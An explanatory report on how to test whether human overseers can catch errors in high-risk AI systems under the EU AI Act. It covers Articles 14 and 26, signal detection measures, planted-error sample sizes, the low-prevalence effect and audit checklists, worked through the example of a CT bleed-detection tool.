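# Testing whether people can oversee high-risk AI systems through the interfaces they are given

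## Who oversees a high-risk AI system, and what the law expects of them

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned task of monitoring the system and intervening when its operation or output creates a risk. The person who does this, the overseer, works through an oversight interface, which consists of the displays, alerts, explanations and controls used to monitor and correct the system. Lawmakers rely on overseers to catch the system's errors in fields ranging from medical diagnosis to border control. Evidence is needed to show whether a particular overseer can do this with a particular interface.

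*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for an acute haemorrhage, a fresh bleed. The tool highlights suspect regions of the scan and gives a probability that a bleed is present. A radiologist or an emergency clinician looks at these flags, reads the images and decides, often in a hurry, whether the patient needs treatment. The clinician can agree with the tool, look at parts of the scan that it left unmarked, or reject the flag and write a different diagnosis. If the tool misses a bleed and the clinician goes along with it, the patient is treated late or not at all. If the tool flags a bleed that is not there and the clinician agrees, the patient may undergo a needless procedure. A benefits caseworker who sees a risk score beside an application is in a similar position, but while the clinician can check the tool's output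 against the scan, the caseworker may have little beyond the file from which the score came.

In the same example, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the tool's accuracy over time. Gaube and colleagues treat the clinician at the screen as a user of the tool and the senior radiologist as the one who oversees it. But they also describe a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for a single patient as exercising real-time oversight, so one person can be both user and overseer. By their definition, a person is an overseer only if someone has given them that job and trained them for it.

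### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The oversight duties in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Annex I lists EU product laws and broadly covers AI systems that are products under those laws or safety components of such products. The CT tool would most likely qualify under Annex I, because those laws cover medical devices. A score that helps decide who receives a public benefit would qualify under Annex III.

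Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq of the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines. Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and a recruiter's signature at the end of the process does not change the purpose of a tool that ranks job applicants. The draft treats human oversight as a requirement for systems already classed as high-risk.

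Two kinds of organisation carry most of the duties. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. The deployer is whoever is "using an AI system under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, according to the text of the Act reproduced by VDE, a German technology association. In the CT case, the company that sells the tool is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the clinician is neither.

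Engineers would often call the clinician the "operator", but that word has another meaning in the Act. A table from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, shows that it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that "users" are not among the Act's actors. The Act's only term for the clinician is the long phrase "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", which can be shortened to "overseer".

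### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on oversight. As worded in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, it first requires providers to build high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. All of them must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

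The Article then sets out five abilities that the system must make possible for the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The first requirement is that the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. For the CT tool, this would include knowing whether it does worse on cases such as small bleeds or blurred scans. A manual or a training day can teach that. Detecting a change in accuracy is harder, because a clinician who sees one scan at a time is unlikely to notice that accuracy has slipped over a month.

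The next clause concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without checking it enough. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, especially where the system provides recommendations for decisions that people make. This is arguably the weakest of the five clauses, because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias, not that they can resist it. A warning banner might satisfy the clause even if clinicians still agreed with wrong scores as often as before.

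The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. A clinician can read a screen easily and still misinterpret it, because the same display can mean different things. A score of 0.8 may mean that eight in ten scans with that score contain a bleed, or it may be an internal number that only ranks scans from less to more suspicious. A highlighted region may show where the tool locates the bleed, or only which pixels affected the score most.

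The overseer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to override its output by disregarding, replacing or reversing it. How much power this gives depends heavily on when the overseer sees the output. If the tool has already moved a patient to the back of the queue by the time the clinician sees the score, a reject button gives the clinician less power than the clause seems to require.

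Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it, using a "stop" button or something similar, and leave it in a safe state. The CT tool is easy to halt because a human can then read the scans in the usual order. Halting a moving machine could injure someone, which is presumably why the clause mentions a safe state.

If a system identifies people remotely by their biometric features, the law also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may lift this rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. This exception covers many of the likely uses of these systems.

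All five abilities concern what the system makes possible, so a provider could enable every one of them and the overseer could still fail to exercise them. The Article does not set a share of errors that the overseer has to catch or a method for showing that oversight works. The technical standards that might specify these are still drafts.

### What Article 26(2) requires of the deployer

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, paragraph 2, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The paragraph does not define these terms, but the CT case suggests what they involve. Competence would mean that the clinician can read a head scan without the tool. Training would cover this tool in particular, including how it fails. The clinician has authority if colleagues act on the clinician's diagnosis when it contradicts the score,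 and has support if the rota leaves time to look at the images and there is somebody to call about a doubtful one.

Organisations seem tempted to rely on paperwork to prove all this. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show that someone holds the role, but it is poor evidence of competence and does not show how much time the person has for each case.

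Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources for the oversight measures that the provider has identified, while Articles 26(5), 72 and 73 deal with monitoring and with reporting problems back. This division of responsibility makes oversight harder to test. When a hospital deploys a system, for example, the provider has designed the interface before meeting the clinicians, and the hospital chooses the clinicians and their working conditions but cannot change the interface. A provider's trial with hired radiologists in a quiet room therefore does not cover night-shift conditions, and the hospital's training records do not cover the interface.

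### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bears the date of 8 July 2026 and postponed them. The amended *Article 113* sets two dates for the part of the Act that contains both Article 14 and Article 26:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I.

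The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, so providers and deployers gained sixteen months. The delay also sets back research, because organisations that would have had to arrange oversight under the Act from the summer of 2026 can now wait. Much of what is known about overseers therefore comes from experiments, older industries such as aviation, and public bodies that already use such systems.

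### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

"Oversight" covers at least three working arrangements, and they put different demands on the person.

In one arrangement, usually called "human in the loop", a person approves every output before it takes effect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) explains the term as a set-up where people take an active part in the system's operating cycle. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* describes a trend among London councils of designating an officer to review what an AI system produces and then correct it, approve it or use it to inform a decision. The clinician who reads each flagged scan works this way too. The danger is that the checking becomes routine. If the tool is right on most scans, the clinician spends most of the day confirming correct answers and has to bring the same attention to the rare wrong one.

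In another arrangement, which engineers call "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary, as when someone supervises an automated vehicle. This person may have nothing to do for long stretches and then has to notice a problem, understand it and take over before harm occurs. If a hospital let the CT tool sort incoming patients automatically while a clinician watched the queue, it would move from approval to monitoring without changing the tool.

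A person can also review outputs afterwards, as the senior radiologist does in an audit. This is too late for a patient the hospital has already sent home, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows. Gaube and colleagues use "systemic oversight" to mean monitoring that leads people to retrain or redesign a system, and they give fairness between groups as an example of what to monitor across many decisions.

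Article 14 fits approval and live monitoring best, because it concerns oversight while the system is in use, though the word "reverse" leaves some room for later correction. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper on automated decision-making (EDPS, 2025) also covers only real-time oversight. Many organisations will combine the arrangements, but good results in one are weak evidence about another. A radiologist who audits scans very carefully at a desk may do badly when watching an automated queue.

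### Why a person and a usable screen may not be enough

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights stated in September 2026 that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement. The statement appears in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, the press release for the committee's report of 14 September. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains the committee's view that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output has not simply shaped. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writes in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

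The UK regulator's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that, under data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated, and so falls under special rules, if no person had a meaningful part in it. If a token reviewer were enough, an organisation could avoid those rules by hiring someone to click "approve". The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the government to rule this out in regulations, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The recommendation is not yet law. The committee based it on a view of what people are owed and did not measure how well reviewers perform.

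A good interface does not guarantee effective oversight either. Usability is how well, how quickly and with what satisfaction people can carry out tasks with an interface. Oversight effectiveness is how far the overseer's presence reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. Suppose the CT tool misses a small bleed, marking no region and showing a low score on a clear, uncluttered display. The clinician glances at the scan, agrees within two seconds and opens the next one. A usability test could record this as a success because the clinician finished the task fast, pressed no wrong button and liked the screen, even though the patient's bleed remains untreated. A tidier display might even make oversight less effective if it makes agreeing with the tool easier than examining the scan.

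Some obstacles lie outside the interface. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer must understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it, and that overseers sometimes introduce errors of their own. They warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Crick similarly argues that an override button offers little assurance if the overseer does not properly understand it, if managers discourage its use, or if there is no time to press it.

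Crick cites a 2022 review in which Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often assume people can do things that, on the empirical evidence, they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. This is a serious objection to requiring oversight by law and doing nothing more. But the review examined policies, and a particular radiologist using a particular tool may do better or worse than the general evidence suggests.

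## What a test of oversight has to measure

Testers have to decide what counts as good oversight before they can measure how well a radiologist oversees an AI tool. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm: handover, error detection and synergy. An overseer can do well at one and badly at another, so testers need to know which they are testing.

### Handover, error detection and synergy

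Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Suppose the CT tool crashes during a night shift, or a new scanner produces images that the tool cannot process properly. The clinicians have to notice and go back to reading the scans unaided. Testers can stage such a failure and time how long the clinicians take to notice it and to do something useful about it. They should also check whether the action was right, and count the times a clinician took over from a tool that was working normally.

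Error detection means that the overseer identifies an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. Testers can score this only on cases where they already know the right answer. Gaube and colleagues point out that success depends partly on the overseer's ability, and partly on how detectable the errors are and how well the available interventions work. It therefore makes sense to record separately whether the clinician noticed the problem, overrode the tool, and made a correct new diagnosis. A clinician who rejects a false "no bleed" result but then reports a bleed in the wrong place has detected the error without fully correcting it.

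Synergy means that the person and the system together perform better than either does alone. To show this, testers need results on comparable cases from the clinicians alone, the tool alone, and both together. If the clinicians alone are right on 85% of scans, the tool alone on 92%, and the two together on 89%, the tool has helped the clinicians, but there is no synergy because the two together do worse than the tool alone.

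Whether 89% counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest two possible criteria: people and the AI together perform better than the AI alone, or they perform no worse than unassisted people. The imaginary hospital meets only the second. Article 14 of the AI Act is about reducing the risks of a system in use, so the comparison with the AI alone seems closer to its purpose. The comparison with unassisted clinicians shows whether the hospital should be using the AI at all.

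All these percentages weight every mistake equally. A missed large bleed usually does more harm than a missed trace of old blood, so a test of harm reduction also has to grade errors by severity.

### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions describe the overseer rather than the result of the oversight. Testers can look for each, though some are much easier to observe than others.

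Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Testers can check for pseudo-options by tracing the effects of an override. For example, if a clinician rejects a "no bleed" result, testers can check whether the patient moves up the queue and the ward receives the corrected diagnosis. An override that changes only the tool's own log would fail this check.

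Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation in which they have to decide. This includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. Testers can ask clinicians to explain what a score of 0.8 means, predict which scans the tool will get wrong, and describe what happens after they press "reject", then compare the answers with the facts.

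Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and follow through with it, which includes being awake and able to pay attention. They describe someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A twenty-minute session with rested volunteers is unlikely to reveal this problem. Testers need to run sessions about as long as a real shift and compare the errors caught near the beginning with those caught near the end.

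Fitting intentions are the hardest to test. The overseer has to want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for people of colour. This person might have excellent knowledge and full authority. An interview would probably not expose the problem, but comparing overrides across groups of applicants might.

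Ordinary incentives can also weaken oversight. Even a conscientious clinician may let some doubtful outputs through if agreeing with the tool takes one click and disagreeing requires a written report. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, although designers may be unable to stop someone with bad ones.

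Asking overseers whether they feel informed and in control may be an unreliable test of oversight. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These were perceptions, so they do not show that the participants actually knew less. A clinician's answer to "do you understand the tool?" may partly reflect how much say the clinician has over the outcome.

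Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague in their four conditions, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different levels of knowledge and control. This makes the definition flexible, but testers cannot establish that a clinician knows enough without seeing whether the clinician catches errors. The conditions are probably most useful for explaining a bad result. Gaube and colleagues offer a similar breakdown of monitoring, in which the relevant cue has to be available and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. A clinician may miss a bleed because the display hides the relevant slice of the scan, which is plainly a fault of the interface. The clinician may also overlook a visible patch or mistake it for a blur, and in those cases the interface is less clearly at fault.

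### Hits, false alarms and the overseer's threshold

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that effective oversight depends crucially on reliably detecting errors. It proposes studying error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze decisions based on uncertain evidence. The "signal" here is an error by the AI system.

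Every output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. If the tool reports "no bleed", a pale patch on the scan is evidence against it. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average than correct ones, but the amounts overlap because some bleeds are almost invisible and some healthy scans look odd. The overseer rejects an output when the evidence passes their own threshold.

Testers first measure the hit rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer rejects. The hit rate means little by itself, because an overseer who rejects every output has a hit rate of 100%.

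From these two rates, testers can calculate how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from correct ones (sensitivity, written d′) and how much evidence the overseer wants before rejecting an output (the criterion, written c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains d′ as the distance between the averages of the two distributions of evidence. An overseer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A c of 0 puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. A positive c means the overseer wants strong evidence before rejecting anything, and a negative c means the overseer rejects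 readily.

The formulas assume that both distributions are bell curves of the same width, which may not hold for real scans. z is also undefined at 0% and 100%, so testers usually adjust such results by half a case. For example, they count an overseer who catches 20 errors out of 20 as having caught 19.5.

Readers who compare studies also need to check what each study counts as the signal. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses the same formulas, but a "hit" in its experiment is finding a theme in a word puzzle, not catching an AI error. Its main finding is that interfaces that gave a recommendation lowered people's threshold for saying that a theme was present, while overall accuracy did not differ significantly. This is a good reason to report c as well as accuracy.

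d′ and c are worth separating because the remedies differ. If d′ is low, the overseer probably needs clearer evidence, better training or more time. If d′ is good but the overseer still lets too many errors through, changing the instructions or making it easier to override the system may help. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies signal detection theory in this way to investigate how information design affects people's ability to check what an AI system has extracted.

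### How an overseer can catch most errors and still do harm

Suppose the CT tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the 950 correct ones.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Tool is correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Since z(60%) is about 0.253 and z(10%) is about −1.282, d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. The overseer is clearly better than chance at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but leans towards accepting outputs in general.

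Now suppose that each override flips the outcome, so that "bleed" becomes "no bleed" and vice versa. The overseer corrects 30 errors but creates 95, and the 20 missed errors remain. The hospital therefore makes 115 errors with the overseer, compared with 50 if nobody had checked the tool.

The reason is that correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one. To break even, the overseer could wrongly reject at most 30 of the 950 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of about 3.2%. Even an overseer who caught all 50 errors would do more harm than good with a false alarm rate above about 5.3%. As the tool gets more accurate, this limit falls, because the overseer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly reject.

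Telling this overseer to be more cautious would not help much. If d′ stays at 1.53 and the bell-curve assumptions hold, an overseer using the best possible threshold would catch only about 12% of the errors and reject about 0.4% of the correct outputs. That leaves about 47 errors per 1,000 instead of 50. To do much better than the tool alone, the overseer has to get better at distinguishing wrong outputs from correct ones.

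This calculation depends on two assumptions that testers should check. The first is that an override reverses the outcome. In many hospitals it would more likely prompt a second reading, and most false alarms would then take up time but do little other harm. The second is that both kinds of error are equally bad. If letting a wrong output through does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, this overseer is worth having even with 115 errors. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* makes a similar point about AI systems that check pills. A false alarm may cause a minor disruption, but a miss could lead to a dispensing error, so a system that flags readily is safer. Testers should decide how to weight the two kinds of error before they see the results, because weights chosen afterwards can make almost any result look acceptable.

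The example also shows why the number of overrides is a poor measure. A manager who saw 125 overrides in the log might conclude that the clinician was vigilant, although only 24% of them were justified.

### How many planted errors a claim needs

To measure a hit rate, testers need outputs they know to be wrong. They usually have to insert some on purpose, called planted errors. Suppose a provider wants to claim that overseers miss fewer than 5% of the tool's errors. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, overseers would have a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching all of n independent planted errors. That chance is about 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.8% for 59. So if overseers catch all 59, the provider can claim a miss rate under 5% with 95% confidence.

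A test of that size can't support the claim if overseers miss even one error. A test that allows for one miss needs 93 planted errors. The provider has to choose the number of planted errors in advance, because someone who keeps adding errors until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck. Small tests also give imprecise estimates of ordinary hit rates. If overseers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the measured hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 72%.

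Repeated trials with the same person are usually not independent. Suppose six clinicians each see ten planted errors, which makes 60 trials. Some clinicians are better at catching errors than others, so one who has caught the first five is more likely to catch the next five, and those later successes add less information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how much more alike one person's results are than results from different people. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, and the 60 trials are equivalent to only about 21 independent ones. Catching every error then supports a claim that the miss rate is under about 13%, rather than the 5% that 60 independent trials would support.

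The value of ρ in this example is illustrative. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test in which nobody misses anything, because everyone has the same score, so they have to take it from earlier data or make a cautious guess.

Repeating the same cases causes a similar problem. If sixty clinicians all look at the same planted error, we learn a good deal about how clinicians handle that scan but very little about how they would handle others. To support a claim about the tool's errors in general, a test must include many different errors as well as many overseers. Such a test is much larger than a usability test, where a handful of participants may be enough to find problems with an interface.

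### Rare errors are easier to miss

If the tool is wrong on 5% of scans, a test with 59 errors at the natural rate needs 1,180 scans. If it is wrong on one scan in 1,000, the test needs 59,000. Testers could save time by making half the outputs wrong, but this can change the share of errors people catch, because people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

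In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. When tools were rare, the volunteers got used to finding nothing and gave up searching sooner.

Later researchers disagreed about the cause. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. This suggested that people often saw the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used more difficult images resembling luggage scans and found that many misses remained. So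 an undo button may remove some of these errors, but probably not all of them when the target is hard to see.

Wolfe and colleagues concluded in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that low prevalence appears mainly to change people's criterion, in signal detection terms. People could still tell whether a target was present about as well, but they wanted more evidence before they said that one was there. Short bursts of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback helped them keep a better criterion afterwards.

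The effect also occurs among professionals. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how radiologists read the same breast scans in two settings. The radiologists missed about 12% of the cancers when half of the cases had cancer, and about 30% when the researchers mixed the scans into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

These people were searching images themselves, not checking an AI system, so the size of the effect may differ for overseers. But an AI error is a rare target too, and it becomes rarer as the system improves. A hit rate from a test in which half the outputs are wrong is therefore likely to be higher than the hit rate in real use. Testers should keep the error rate as close to the real one as is practical, and always report the rate they used.

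### What questionnaires and probes can add

Many evaluations of interfaces rely on questionnaires because they are cheap and quick. The best known is probably the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in 1986. People rate their agreement with ten statements, such as that the system is easy to use, from 1 to 5. To score the scale, testers subtract 1 from each answer to a positive (odd-numbered) statement, subtract each answer to a negative (even-numbered) statement from 5, add up the results and multiply by 2.5. Someone who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one gets 75.

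Scores on the System Usability Scale run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. Jeff Sauro, a usability researcher, found an average score of 68 across about 500 studies. None of the scale's ten statements is about the correctness of the system's output or the user's decisions.

NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, measures perceived workload. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the scales in pairs to show which mattered most, and the testers use those choices to weight the ratings. Many researchers skip this step and take a simple average. A high score can be a sign that the overseer has too much to do, but a low score may mean either that the task is easy or that the overseer has stopped checking.

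Situation-awareness probes are more objective because testers can mark the answers right or wrong. Mica Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) describes a method in which testers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, hide the displays and ask what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In other methods, testers ask questions while the task continues and time the answers. A clinician watching an automated queue might be asked which patient has waited longest or whether the tool is flagging unusually few scans. Probes suit handover well, but a person may describe the situation perfectly and still not act. The questions may also alert the person to something they would otherwise have overlooked.

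Trust questionnaires measure how far people say they rely on a system or feel wary of it. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) presents a scale of twelve statements, each rated from 1 to 7. A higher score is not necessarily better, because people should trust a good system more than a bad one. Ratings can also be slow to reflect changes in the system. When Schlicker and colleagues reduced an AI system's accuracy from 90% to 0% in stages, the average trust rating of 48 physicians and final-year medical students fell only from 3.40 to 3.03.

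None of these instruments measures whether the overseer catches wrong outputs, leaves correct ones alone or prevents harm. They can help explain a result, for instance when a low hit rate coincides with severe time pressure. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, proposes evaluating oversight by whether people detect and override erroneous outputs, whether they follow the oversight protocol, and how performance develops over the long term. It suggests combining these measurements with qualitative methods.

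### When there is no agreed right answer

To calculate a hit rate, testers must know which outputs were wrong. For a CT scan, a panel of specialists or a later scan can usually show this. For a tool that ranks job applicants, people may disagree about whether a ranking is fair even when they have all the facts. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that fairness has several definitions, which cannot all be satisfied at once.

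If a tool shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the shortlist is unfair under a standard that requires equal selection rates. Whether it is fair under a standard that requires only that equally qualified people have the same chance depends on the applicants' qualifications and on what counts as a qualification. A recruiter who flags the shortlist therefore scores a hit under the first standard but may score a false alarm under the second.

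Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that a signal detection test of fairness requires testers to choose a standard. The testers can then calculate d′ and c as before, but the results hold only for that standard. An overseer who consistently applies a different one will look insensitive or biased.

The criterion is particularly hard to interpret when overseers judge fairness. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), which uses signal detection theory to study how people perceive discrimination in corporate decisions, reports that the harm done by discriminatory outcomes had a small effect on sensitivity and a large effect on response bias. The paper links the effect on bias to the standard of fairness that observers settle on. An overseer with a low threshold for calling a ranking unfair may be making a moral judgement, so testers should not automatically treat the low threshold as a mistake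 to train away.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by planting cases on which most standards agree, such as two applications that are given very different scores even though they differ only in the applicant's sex. But the test would then cover only blatant discrimination. A recruiter who catches it may still not notice that a tool marks down applicants for career breaks, which affects more women than men.

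For less obvious cases, the testers should publish the standard and say who chose it before the test, then show afterwards how the results change under a reasonable alternative. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement can count as compliant, and an organisation can justify nearly anything in hindsight. A panel of judges can show how much agreement there is. If the panel splits evenly on a ranking, the testers can report which side the overseer took and why, but should leave that case out of the hit rate.

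## Document checks and usability tests before release

Before releasing a system, a provider can try to show that people are able to oversee it, and there are two broad ways to do this. An auditor can go through a checklist of documents, functions and training records, or researchers can have overseers use the system and measure what they do. Langer and colleagues describe these as two ends of a range and expect compliance testing under the AI Act to fall somewhere along it.

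### What a checklist can establish

Langer and colleagues give three sample checklist items, all close to the wording of Article 14. An auditor would confirm that the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI outputs, that the overseer has had enough training to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and that there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) has the auditor confirm that a person can take control of the system at any time, assess whether people can supervise it and intervene, and check that it records its actions and decisions.

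The case for checklists is mostly practical. They are inexpensive, they need no volunteers, and two auditors who ask the makers of two rival CT tools the same questions can compare the answers. An inspection can also reveal some faults in oversight, such as an override that changes only the tool's own log.

Items about people are much weaker. The imaginary overseer who turned 50 errors into 115 could have passed such checks with a signed record of attending the course on automation bias and a working stop button within reach. An item that requires "adequate" training leaves the auditor to decide what counts as adequate. More detailed items help a little, but Langer and colleagues point out that the list could grow indefinitely, because an auditor could also ask about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of an oversight shift.

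Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity, without an outside body. The person who fills in the list and decides whether the training was adequate will therefore often work for the company that wants to sell the system. Even if that person is honest, they can easily pass a vague item.

Sometimes the provider can't answer the question. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into a toolkit of guiding questions for AI recruitment tools. They considered a tool built on another company's general-purpose model, whose provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The recruiters who use the tool may then struggle to oversee it. A provider that does not know where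 the model fails can hardly train overseers to watch for those failures. The toolkit is meant to help providers collect evidence and think critically about their design, but Punzi and colleagues leave its empirical evaluation to future work.

### What a trial adds, and how to combine the two

In a usability test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving two groups different kinds of explanation. Unlike a checklist, a usability test can produce direct evidence that oversight works.

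Trials are expensive, however. Langer and colleagues note that they need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that reliable conclusions often require several studies. Results also go out of date. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a later version of the paper, lists the timing of repeat tests among the main complications. If the maker of the CT tool updates it four times a year, a full trial after every update would be hard to pay for, but a trial of a version no hospital still uses is of little use.

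Tests with people are also harder to compare than they seem. In *Comparative Usability Evaluation* (2004), Molich, Ede and colleagues had nine teams independently evaluate Hotmail, an email website. Of the 310 different problems the teams reported, 232 appeared in only one team's report, and just two appeared in the reports of six or more teams. These findings may not carry over to high-risk AI systems, and the teams probably disagreed partly because they chose different tasks. Still, a regulator who receives usability reports on two CT tools should check that the testers set the same tasks before concluding that the tool with fewer reported problems is better.

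Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running a trial only if the checklist result is not clear enough. This would save a lot of money, but it would miss the most worrying case, in which an overseer has the training, the warning and the stop button and still catches few errors. The checklist would give a clear result in that case, so no trial would follow.

It would probably be better to divide the work by subject, so that auditors inspect what they can inspect and testers measure whatever depends on people's performance. For the CT tool, the division might look like this:

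| Ability under Article 14 | What an auditor can confirm | What a test with clinicians can show |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | The manual names the kinds of scan that the tool handles badly | Clinicians can predict which scans the tool will get wrong |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Clinicians attended a course on it | Clinicians reject wrong scores that look plausible |
| Interpret the output | The screen explains the score | Clinicians know what a score of 0.8 means |
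| Override the output | Rejecting a result moves the patient in the queue | Clinicians reject the right results, and soon enough |
| Stop the system safely | The tool halts and the ordinary queue returns | Clinicians notice a failure and halt the tool |

The items in the middle column take little enough effort to repeat after every update. Those in the right-hand column need a trial, and its size should depend on how much harm an uncaught error could do.

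### The draft European standard

European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. If the European Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems built to the standard will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

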